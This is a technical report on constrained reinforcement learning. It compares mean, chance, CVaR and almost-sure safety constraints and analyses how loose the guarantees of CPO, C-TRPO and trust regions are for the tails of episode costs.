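# Batch-level and per-trajectory safety constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

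## Safety budgets, episode costs and what it means to check them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a numerical safety cost and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room might incur one unit of cost for every moment it spends in a danger zone. Because cost varies between attempts, the limit can apply either to the average over many attempts or to each attempt individually. Most algorithms in the field apply it to the average.

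The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the policy, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout. The safety costs of one episode add up to the *episode cost* C, which is never negative, and the *budget* d is the limit on it. C varies between episodes even when the policy is fixed, because starting positions differ and the policy chooses its actions at random. The *cost distribution* describes this variation, and the episodes with the highest costs form its *tail*. In each round of training, the algorithm runs the current policy for a number of episodes, called the *batch*, and then uses them to update the policy.

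The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward for each transition, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each transition and a budget. If R is the total reward of an episode, the problem is:

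maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

The expectation E runs over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

Researchers commonly test their algorithms on the simulated robots in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023). In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs cost when it enters hazard areas or, in some tasks, touches obstacles. In its locomotion tasks, a robot gains reward by moving fast and incurs one unit of cost for every step above a speed limit. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the usual budget is 25, so a running robot may exceed the speed limit on 2.5% of the steps in a full episode. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, exceeded this budget, averaging a cost of 48 per episode on one of the easier navigation tasks and 944 with a four-legged runner.

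### Four standards

The table compares a limit on E[C] with three other ways to hold a policy to a budget. It applies all four, with d = 25, to an example from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, in which a policy's episode cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other 10.

| Standard | Formula | The 90/10 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean constraint | E[C] ≤ d | Mean 10: passes |
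| Chance constraint | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Probability 0.1: passes only if δ is at least 0.1 |
| CVaR constraint at a = 0.1 | CVaR(a) ≤ d | CVaR 100: fails |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Fails |

In the chance constraint, δ is the share of episodes that may exceed the budget. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst fraction a of episodes. To define it exactly, let q(u) be the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes does not exceed. Then

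CVaR(a) = (1/a) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − a to 1.

For 100 evaluation episodes and a = 0.1, CVaR is the mean of the ten highest episode costs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) specifies CVaR by the confidence level, whereas Tetteh and Fleming use the tail fraction, so a CVaR "at 0.95" in *BCPPO* covers the worst 5%.

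The choice of a matters as much as the choice of standard. For the 90/10 policy, CVaR stays at 100 for every a up to 0.1, then falls as zero-cost episodes enter the average, reaching 25 at a = 0.4.

The almost-sure constraint is the strict form of a per-trajectory constraint. It implies the other three, because if no episode's cost exceeds d, then no average of episode costs does, and the share of episodes above d is zero. A CVaR constraint implies the mean constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = a. If the average cost of the worst fraction a of episodes is within d, then the lowest cost in that fraction is too. The remaining episodes cost no more than that, so at least a share 1 − a of all episodes is within d.

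The converses of these implications are all false. Suppose the ten worst episodes of a hundred consist of nine with a cost of 20 and one with a cost of 70. Their average is 25, so the policy meets the CVaR constraint, although one episode's cost is nearly three times the budget. The mean and chance constraints do not imply each other. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but its mean cost is 50, which is above the budget. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest meets the mean constraint, with a mean cost of 24.96, but exceeds the budget in 96% of episodes.

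### What a limit on the mean guarantees

Because costs are never negative, a mean constraint does restrict the tail, though weakly. One restriction is Markov's inequality. Take any k > 0. In an episode with C ≥ kd the cost is at least kd, and in every other episode it is at least zero, so

E[C] ≥ kd × P(C ≥ kd).

If E[C] ≤ d, dividing by kd gives P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k. With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most one in forty can cost 1,000 or more. This bound is tight, because a policy whose episodes cost exactly kd with probability 1/k and zero otherwise reaches it. Hou and colleagues use an example of this kind, in which 95% of episodes cost nothing and 5% cost L, so the policy passes whenever 0.05L is within the budget. At d = 25, that allows L = 500. For k = 1 the bound is 1, which excludes nothing, so almost every episode can slightly exceed the budget.

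The matching result for CVaR takes one line. The mean is the integral of q(u) from 0 to 1. Leaving out the part from 0 to 1 − a can only make it smaller, and what remains is a × CVaR(a). Hence

CVaR(a) ≤ E[C]/a.

A mean of 25 therefore guarantees only that the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 250. To guarantee that the worst tenth averages at most 25, the mean has to be at most 2.5. The worst tenth of the 90/10 policy's episodes averages exactly the maximum its mean allows (10/0.1 = 100), because all the policy's cost falls in those episodes.

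An algorithm that controls only average cost can still limit the tail of the cost distribution if its designer sets the target ten times lower, but it then rejects harmless policies. For example, a policy with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode satisfies all four standards at d = 25, but its mean cost is eight times the lowered target of 2.5.

The same trade-off arises when the danger is a single event, such as a collision. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is no larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Limiting the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but it can be very conservative. For example, if a policy enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and then stays there for 100 steps, its expected number of unsafe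 steps is 1, a hundred times the probability that the designer cares about. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost function can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent.

### Where the average enters

An algorithm's stated constraint, training signal and reported score can each be based on the average or on single episodes, and the three need not match. PPO-Lagrangian uses the mean for all three. It adds to PPO a cost penalty whose weight grows while mean cost exceeds the budget. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, a 2026 method, adjusts its penalty according to the CVaR of recent episodes, but its Safety-Gymnasium tables give mean cost, as Tetteh and Fleming point out. For BCPPO, Hou and colleagues state a limit on mean cost but train on mean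 cost plus a penalty on actions where several cost predictors disagree. They report CVaR as well as reward, and write that the penalty carries no safety guarantee.

A good CVaR score from such a method is evidence about the policies it produced in those tests, but the method still does not constrain the tail. Standard algorithms that constrain only mean cost often have poor tails. Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs that can reach many times the budget, which a table of mean costs would not show.

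During training, an algorithm cannot observe E[C] directly and has only the costs in a batch of episodes. Ji and colleagues train their single-agent algorithms on batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. For the 90/10 policy, the mean cost of 20 episodes is within 25 about 99% of the time. Passing this policy is correct under the mean constraint, but the batch mean gives no information about the tail. The policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of twenty on average has a true mean of twice the budget, yet 36% of its batches contain no costly episode and have a mean of zero. A batch-level check, which tests a statistic of the whole batch, can therefore pass a policy that violates the constraint the check is meant to enforce.

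Final scores have the same weakness. Ji and colleagues average over ten evaluation runs, and the 90/10 policy has about a 35% chance of producing no costly episodes in ten.

Stricter constraints are still subject to sampling error. A chance constraint concerns single episodes, but an algorithm estimates it from a batch by marking each episode as safe or unsafe and computing the unsafe share, as Mestres and colleagues do. With 20 episodes, the smallest nonzero share is 5%, so one batch cannot distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 3%. In their safety proof, the number of episodes sufficient for one update grows with the inverse square of the tolerated sampling error. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, one term of the formula alone comes to roughly 88,000. That number is sufficient even in the worst case, and practical training uses far fewer episodes.

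A single over-budget episode shows that a policy violates the almost-sure constraint, but sampling episodes can't prove that a policy satisfies it. For example, a policy that exceeds the budget in 1% of episodes still has about a 13% chance of staying within it for 200 episodes in a row. A guarantee has to come from the structure of the problem or of the policy.

### Sample-path constraints

The distinction predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) studied processes that run forever and required the time-average cost to stay below a limit with probability one. They compared this *sample-path constraint* with the more common limit on expected average cost. The two constraints are equivalent for certain classes of process, but they have different feasible and optimal policies for many others.

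The law of large numbers explains the agreement. If a process keeps returning to the same set of states, the average cost of almost every run settles at the expected value. The agreement fails when the process can enter one of several separate regions and never leave, because each run then settles at the average cost of its own region, while the expectation averages over all of them. Ross and Varadarajan treated this case in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) by splitting the states into such regions and a remainder that the process eventually leaves.

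There is no such convergence within a 1,000-step episode. In the navigation tasks, each reset draws a new layout of goals and hazards, and the episode ends before the random variation averages out. The budget also applies to the total cost of the episode rather than to a long-run rate.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that mixing regions under an expected constraint can make the best policy from the starting state stop being best at a state it later reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give the example of a lottery player who wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 0.3. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal policy squanders the winnings, because going broke after such an unlikely win barely changes the expectation. A sample-path constraint rules this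 out.

A constraint that must hold with probability one can also rule out every policy. In Haviv's own example, the process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, above the limit of 12.5%. No decision affects that chance, so no policy satisfies the limit with probability one. Chong and colleagues would constrain only the consequences of decisions, which is sensible but requires knowing in advance which harms the agent can influence, and that is seldom obvious for a robot in a random layout.

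An almost-sure budget can also require a policy with memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which moving left brings reward and damage, and moving right ends the episode. With a damage budget of ten, the best policy goes left ten times and then right, so it has to track how many times it has gone left. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, and the only such policy that never exceeds the budget goes right immediately. Under the mean constraint, such a policy can go left with probability 10/11 at every step. If each step left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, this policy earns the same average reward as the one that counts, but about 35% of its episodes exceed the budget.

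Expected cost is easier to handle because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward. An algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and proceed as usual, and under mild conditions a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied this formulation, which comes from Altman, to training neural-network policies. The paper's theory limits the discounted cost, in which each cost is multiplied by a factor γ for every step that has passed. At γ = 0.99, the value Ji and colleagues use for training, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

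## Constrained Policy Optimization: a limit on average cost inside a trust region

An algorithm that enforces a mean constraint throughout training has to check that each new policy meets the budget before running it, but the batch contains only the current policy's costs. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, predicts the next policy's mean cost from the current batch. It limits how far the policy may change in one update because the prediction is reliable only for similar policies. CPO was the first general-purpose method for neural-network policies with a guarantee about constraint satisfaction for every policy produced during training, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

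### Advantages, divergences and the trust region

CPO's prediction uses the *advantage function*. Let V(s) be the mean discounted cost from state s onward under the current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the same mean when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The cost advantage is

A_C(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action with a positive cost advantage leads to more cost than the policy's average choice in that state. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The reward advantage A_R is defined the same way, with rewards in place of costs. In practice, a second neural network, the critic, estimates V from the batch.

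Two quantities measure how far apart two action distributions p and q are. The *total variation*, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)).

Suppose the current policy goes left or right with equal probability in some state, and the new policy goes left with probability 57%. The total variation is then 0.07 and the KL divergence about 0.01.

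The *trust region* is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most δ. This δ is unrelated to the δ in the chance constraint. The idea comes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that has no cost constraint.

### The update

Write π_k for the current policy, π for a candidate and J_C for mean discounted cost. CPO chooses the next policy by solving this problem:

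maximise the mean of A_R(s, a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (mean of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and mean KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The states in these means come from the current policy, with less weight on later visits, and the actions come from the candidate. The second line is a batch-level check that adds the predicted change in mean cost to the current policy's mean cost and compares the sum with the budget. The algorithm can make this prediction from existing data by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies.

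Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues simplify it. Let x be the change in the parameters. They approximate the reward objective and the cost constraint by linear functions of x, with gradients g and b. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so they approximate the divergence by the quadratic ½ xᵀHx, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. With a single cost constraint, the simplified problem has a closed-form solution. Inverting H would take too much computation, so they use an iterative approximation, the conjugate gradient method.

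Within the simplified trust region, one update can raise or lower the predicted cost by at most √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). Suppose this maximum is 10 and the budget is 25. If the current mean cost is 10, every allowed step stays within budget, and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At a mean of 20 or 30, it takes the step with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most 25. At a mean of 40, no allowed step brings the predicted cost down to 25, so CPO makes a *recovery update*, which lowers cost and ignores reward. A policy can therefore be well over budget and still receive an update chosen for reward, if that update brings the predicted cost back within the limit.

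Because the approximations can be wrong, a line search then shortens the proposed step until it passes tests on the batch. The OmniSafe software library implements Achiam and colleagues' algorithm with looser tests. It accepts a KL divergence up to 1.5 times the target, and when the current policy exceeds the cost limit, it requires only that predicted cost does not rise.

### Deriving the guarantee

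The starting point is an identity from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford, which recent work such as *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still uses. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[A_C(s, a)],

where A_C belongs to the old policy, but both the states and the actions come from the new one. To see why, note that the advantage is the expected value of the step's cost, plus γ times V at the next state, minus V at the present state. Add these terms along an episode of the new policy, discounting each by its time step. All the V terms cancel except V at the starting state, which leaves the new policy's discounted cost minus the old policy's. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the weights on the states are scaled to add up to 1.

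The identity is exact, but the batch does not contain the states that the new policy will visit. CPO substitutes the old policy's states. Let Ā(s) be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state s, and let

ε = the largest value of |Ā(s)| over all states.

If ρ and ρ′ are the discounted state distributions of the old and new policies, the substitution changes the mean of Ā by at most ε × Σ |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)|. Achiam and colleagues prove that

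Σ |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) × mean TV.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, because a different action now can alter every later state. Dividing by the remaining 1 − γ from the identity gives

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + (mean of Ā)/(1 − γ) + (2γε/(1 − γ)²) × mean TV.

Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest total variation in any state. The new bound uses the average across states, which matches what a trust region controls.

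The trust region limits KL divergence rather than total variation, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two: TV ≤ √(KL/2). The mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean, so the mean total variation is at most √(δ/2). CPO's cost constraint keeps the first two terms on the right at or below d. What remains is Proposition 2 of the paper:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

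Proposition 1 bounds the reward lost in one trust-region update by the same expression, with ε computed from reward advantages. The proof requires the current policy to be an allowed choice, which is true in CPO only while that policy is within budget.

### How much the guarantee allows

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack above the budget is about 1,400ε, where ε is the largest change in expected discounted cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. If going left in some state leads to 10 more units of expected cost than going right, and the new policy moves 7 percentage points of probability from right to left, then ε is at least 0.7 and the slack is at least 980, nearly forty times a budget of 25.

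The bound can even exceed the highest possible cost. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With d = 25, the bound in Proposition 2 is above 100 once ε exceeds 0.054, so it rules out no possible cost. The algorithm also cannot measure ε from its batch, because ε is a maximum over states that may not all be in the batch. The trust region limits only the average change, so the policy can change a lot in rarely visited states, which may be the dangerous ones.

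Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. In theory this keeps every policy within the limit, but its steps are tiny. If predicted cost is 1 below the budget and ε is 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than δ = 0.01. Achiam and colleagues chose the fixed trust region to allow larger steps, although the cost can then exceed the limit.

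Proposition 2 bounds the mean discounted cost after one update. It constrains individual episodes no more than any other limit on the mean does. Ignoring discounting, the 90/10 policy would be 15 units below the limit, so CPO could raise the share of costly episodes to a quarter.

The proposition also assumes exact values for the current policy's mean cost and advantages. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) states the same limitation for its extension of CPO, and points out that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Sampling error alone can be large. For example, if all of a policy's cost falls in rare episodes and the batch contains none of them, CPO starts from an estimated cost of zero.

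### Errors in the predicted cost

Cost critics can also make systematic errors. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently underestimated cost during training, both in CPO and in a method that uses Lagrange multipliers. They attribute this to selection, since an algorithm that searches for low-cost actions tends to pick those whose estimates are too low by chance. Unsafe actions with high rewards can then appear to meet the cost limit. To counter this, the researchers store unsafe states from recent training and raise the estimated cost of similar states.

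Discounting causes another error. Benchmarks such as Safety-Gymnasium limit the undiscounted cost of a finite episode, whereas CPO's advantages are defined for discounted cost over an infinite horizon. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, tested how well such advantages predict the change in undiscounted cost after an update. Even in a simple task, where cost depends only on the agent's position along a line, the prediction error could be larger than the change itself.

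Dai and colleagues instead compute the slope of the undiscounted cost by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion. Among updates close to the limit, their algorithm, CGPO, violated the constraint 14% of the time on a robot-arm task, compared with 31% for CPO, and 6% of the time with a four-legged robot, compared with 25%. Some of this improvement may come from more accurate reward gradients, since the two algorithms compute both reward and cost gradients differently. CGPO also needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model of one, and it still constrains mean cost.

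### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a humanoid. Budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10, and batches contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps.

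CPO kept mean cost close to the limit in all five combinations. A comparison method that used the same trust region but adjusted a penalty weight gradually often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. With the ant in Circle, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and a weight of 5 led to policies that earned no reward.

In four of the five combinations, the main results show a "shaped" cost, which adds the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The added term provides a safety margin, though CPO nearly met the limit without it. At the paper's γ of 0.995, the theoretical bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 5,600ε. The close tracking therefore shows that CPO's cost predictions worked well in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the bound is tight. The curves are averages over training runs, so they don't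 show what happened in individual episodes. Gather is a partial exception because each bomb adds 1 to the cost, so the point mass's limit of 0.1 implies that only about one episode in ten can include a bomb.

### C-TRPO: a trust region of policies that are safe on average

In CPO, the constraint has no effect until the trust region reaches the cost limit. The policy can therefore move straight towards the limit, and estimation errors then push it over. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) addresses this with Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which changes the trust region's distance measure so that steps towards the limit count as longer.

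Let m = d − J_C(π_k) be the remaining margin and x the predicted change in mean cost. C-TRPO maximises predicted reward subject to D ≤ δ, where

D = mean KL(π ‖ π_k) + β × [φ(m − x) − φ(m) + φ′(m) × x].

Here φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep at zero, and β sets the strength of the added term. The experiments use φ(y) = y log y, for which the bracket equals

x − (m − x) × log(m/(m − x)).

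The algorithm sets D to infinity if the cost increase x is at least as large as the margin m. For small x, the bracketed term is roughly x²/(2m), so halving the margin doubles the weight of the same cost increase. Updates near the budget therefore tend to move along the boundary. As β approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

If the algorithm knew the true mean cost of every candidate, the trust region would contain only policies within budget. Training that started from such a policy would never violate the mean constraint. The abstract by Milosevic and colleagues describes C-TRPO as "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training", but this applies to the exact version. The practical one uses the same kind of predicted change as CPO and has a similar worst case:

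J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + x + √(2δ′) γ ε / (1 − γ)², with δ′ = δ − β × [the bracket above].

(The paper multiplies costs by 1 − γ, so its version has one fewer factor of 1 − γ in the denominator.) Even if the added term takes up half of the trust region, the slack at γ = 0.99 falls only from 1,400ε to about 990ε. The authors also prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps and exact gradients never leaves the safe set and converges to an optimal safe policy, but they did not analyse the effect of finite samples.

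Estimation errors can still push the policy over budget, so C-TRPO includes a *gate*, a rule that determines whether the next update raises reward or lowers cost. Once estimated mean cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm makes recovery updates, which lower cost, until the estimate falls to 80% of the budget (20 for a budget of 25).

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The table shows the results for CPO and C-TRPO. Cost regret is the amount by which a policy's mean cost exceeded the budget, summed over all policies during training.

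| Task | Final mean cost: CPO | Final mean cost: C-TRPO | Cost regret: CPO | Cost regret: C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| HopperVelocity | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| CarButton | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
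| RacecarCircle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointPush | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

On three of the four speed-limit tasks, C-TRPO's cost regret was at least 70% lower than CPO's, and its rewards were within 2% of CPO's. On CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush, its regret was within 4% of CPO's and its final mean cost was above 25. The paper classes C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, but bases this on an aggregate over all eight tasks. P3O, which adds a fixed-weight penalty for predicted overruns to PPO, had even lower regret on three of the speed-limit tasks with similar rewards, but its rewards were far lower on PointGoal and RacecarCircle.

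The reshaped trust region contributes to the improvement over CPO. CPO with C-TRPO's 80% recovery rule still had higher regret than C-TRPO without the rule. But C-TRPO is sensitive to the critic, and adding noise to the cost estimates on AntVelocity increased its regret.

C-TRPO still defines safety by average cost, and its authors acknowledge that the framework makes constraints on single episodes harder to model. Their follow-up, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), aims to reduce computation instead. It replaces the reshaped trust region with a penalty on PPO's objective that starts once the predicted cost increase exceeds a set fraction of the remaining margin. Unlike C-TRPO's update, the penalty is also defined for policies that already exceed the cost limit, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step.

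## How far one policy update can move the cost distribution

CPO's guarantee concerns the mean cost after an update, but its trust region also limits how far the rest of the cost distribution can move, because policies that choose similar actions produce similar episodes. Some methods rely on this. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests the distribution of recent episode costs before each update and argues that the trust region limits abrupt changes in that distribution. It does in principle, but at the usual trust-region size and episode length, the guaranteed limit is so loose that it excludes almost nothing.

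The derivation below starts from results that *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for language models, where each token is an action and the text so far is the state. The application to episode cost, the CVaR bound and the worked numbers are this report's own derivations.

### From episodes to tail probabilities

Let H now be the number of steps in an episode. Let P be the probability distribution over whole episodes under the old policy π, and P′ the same distribution under the new policy π′. The states and actions of an episode determine its cost, so "C is above c" describes a particular set of episodes. Total variation limits how far the probability of any event can differ between P and P′, so for every cost level c,

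|P′(C > c) − P(C > c)| ≤ TV(P, P′).

If TV(P, P′) is 0.05 and 10% of the old policy's episodes exceed the budget, then between 5% and 15% of the new policy's episodes do. A trust region limits how much the two policies differ in individual states, not TV(P, P′) itself, but there are two ways to bound TV(P, P′) from the per-state difference.

**(a) Adding up the steps.** Imagine running both policies side by side from the same starting state, with the same random numbers for the environment. Write TV(s) for the total variation between their action distributions in state s. It is possible to draw the two actions so that they agree with probability 1 − TV(s), and the two episodes stay identical for as long as the actions agree. The chance that they first disagree at step t is at most the expected value of TV(s_t) over the old policy's episodes. Hence

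TV(P, P′) ≤ Σ E_old[TV(s_t)], summed over the H steps.

Suppose the KL divergence, averaged over all steps of the old policy's episodes, is at most δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of TV(s_t) is then at most √(δ/2), as in CPO's proof, so the sum is at most H√(δ/2).

**(b) The chain rule for KL divergence.** The probability of an episode is a product of the starting-state probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. In the ratio of P to P′, everything except the action probabilities cancels. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the old policy's episodes gives

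KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ E_old[KL(π ‖ π′) in state s_t] ≤ Hδ.

Pinsker's inequality, applied once to whole episodes, yields

TV(P, P′) ≤ √(Hδ/2).

This bound grows with the square root of the episode length, whereas (a) grows in proportion to it. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality also gives TV(P, P′) ≤ √(1 − exp(−Hδ)). Its bound is weaker for small updates but never exceeds 1.

### Which KL divergence, and whose states

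Bound (b) requires KL(old ‖ new), averaged over the old policy's states. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states TRPO's constraint in this form. Achiam and colleagues write CPO's trust region with KL(new ‖ old), but still average over the old policy's states. The chain rule for KL(new ‖ old) averages over the new policy's states, which the algorithm has not yet visited, so neither version of the chain rule matches CPO's constraint exactly.

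Bound (a) holds in both cases. Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of the KL divergence, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

For small updates, the direction of the KL divergence usually matters little. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that both directions have the same second-order approximation, which CPO also uses to compute its step. But the gap between the two directions has no upper limit. If the old policy brakes with probability 1% in some state and the new policy never brakes there, KL(new ‖ old) is about 0.01 and KL(old ‖ new) is infinite. So (b) is only approximate for CPO and isn't guaranteed.

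Discounting adds another mismatch, because CPO's theory gives later states less weight in the average, while the bounds above count every step equally. A discounted trust region would therefore allow larger policy changes late in the episode.

### The numbers

Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, although episode lengths varied widely. The table gives the three bounds at those lengths for an average KL(old ‖ new) of 0.01. A probability can't change by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no information.

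| Task | Steps H | (a) H√(δ/2) | (b) √(Hδ/2) | (b) √(1 − exp(−Hδ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, point mass | 15 | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Circle, point mass | up to 65 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Circle and Gather, ant | 500 | 35 | 1.6 | 0.997 |
| Circle, humanoid | 1,000 | 71 | 2.2 | 0.99998 |

The bound is informative for the shortest task. If 10% of episodes include a bomb, at most 37% can include one after the next update. At 1,000 steps, the length of a full Safety-Gymnasium episode, one update could turn a policy that almost never exceeds the budget into one that exceeds it in almost every episode.

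Bound (b) guarantees that no tail probability changes by more than 0.05 in a 1,000-step episode only if δ is at most 0.000005, which is 2,000 times smaller than the usual value. Bound (a) requires δ to be 1,000 times smaller still.

Small changes per step can add up to a large change per episode. Suppose an action traps the robot in a hazard, which brings the episode's cost to 30, and an update raises the probability of this action from 0.00001 to 0.001 in every state. The KL divergence is about 0.0009 in one direction and 0.0036 in the other, well inside the trust region. Over 1,000 steps, however, the share of episodes that include the action rises from 1% to 63%. Worst-case bounds are often far from what happens, but bound (b) gives 0.69 for this update, close to the actual change of 0.62. Mean cost rises from 0.3 to 19, so the new policy still meets a mean constraint of 25, although most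 of its episodes exceed 25.

### CVaR can move further

CVaR depends on how costly the worst episodes are as well as on how many there are, so the same update can change it much more. Let C_max be the highest possible episode cost. Within the worst fraction a of episodes, the share of all episodes that cost more than c is the smaller of a and P(C > c). Integrating over c gives another formula for CVaR:

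CVaR(a) = (1/a) × ∫ min(a, P(C > c)) dc, with c running from 0 to C_max.

An update changes P(C > c) by at most TV(P, P′) at every c. The integral therefore changes by at most C_max × TV(P, P′), and

|CVaR′(a) − CVaR(a)| ≤ (C_max/a) × TV(P, P′).

In the speed-limit tasks, C_max is 1,000, so for a = 0.1 and a total variation of 0.05, the bound on the change in CVaR is 500. A policy can reach this bound if 5% of episodes go from a cost of zero to 1,000 and the rest stay at zero, because the average of the worst tenth then rises from 0 to 500. To limit the change in CVaR to 25, bound (b) requires δ to be about 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times smaller than 0.01.

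### Small shifts add up

Even a trust region this small would limit only how fast the cost distribution changes. An update that leaves a policy unchanged satisfies any trust region, even if that policy exceeds its budget in half of its episodes.

Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, so the limits on successive updates add up. If each update can change a tail probability by 0.05, twenty updates can take it from zero to one. A run of 10 million steps with batches of 20,000 steps contains 500 updates.

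A trust region therefore can't replace a test of the tail. At best, it keeps one test's result relevant until the next. Chemingui and colleagues run such a test in their goal-reaching tasks on each batch of 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. At δ = 0.01, the bounds do not guarantee that a policy just inside the limit will stay inside it after the update, so their safety theorem requires a margin that grows with the size of the policy change.

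### Average and per-state trust regions

The trust region is itself a batch-level check, because it limits the average divergence over the states in the batch. Li and colleagues prove that limiting this average does not limit the largest divergence in any one state. In their example, the divergence is 1 in a state that occurs with probability p and zero in every other state. The average shrinks as p does, but the maximum stays at 1.

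With δ = 0.01, the divergence can be 1 in states that make up 1% of the steps. If those states are close to an obstacle, the probability of braking there can fall from 50% to about 3.5% in one update.

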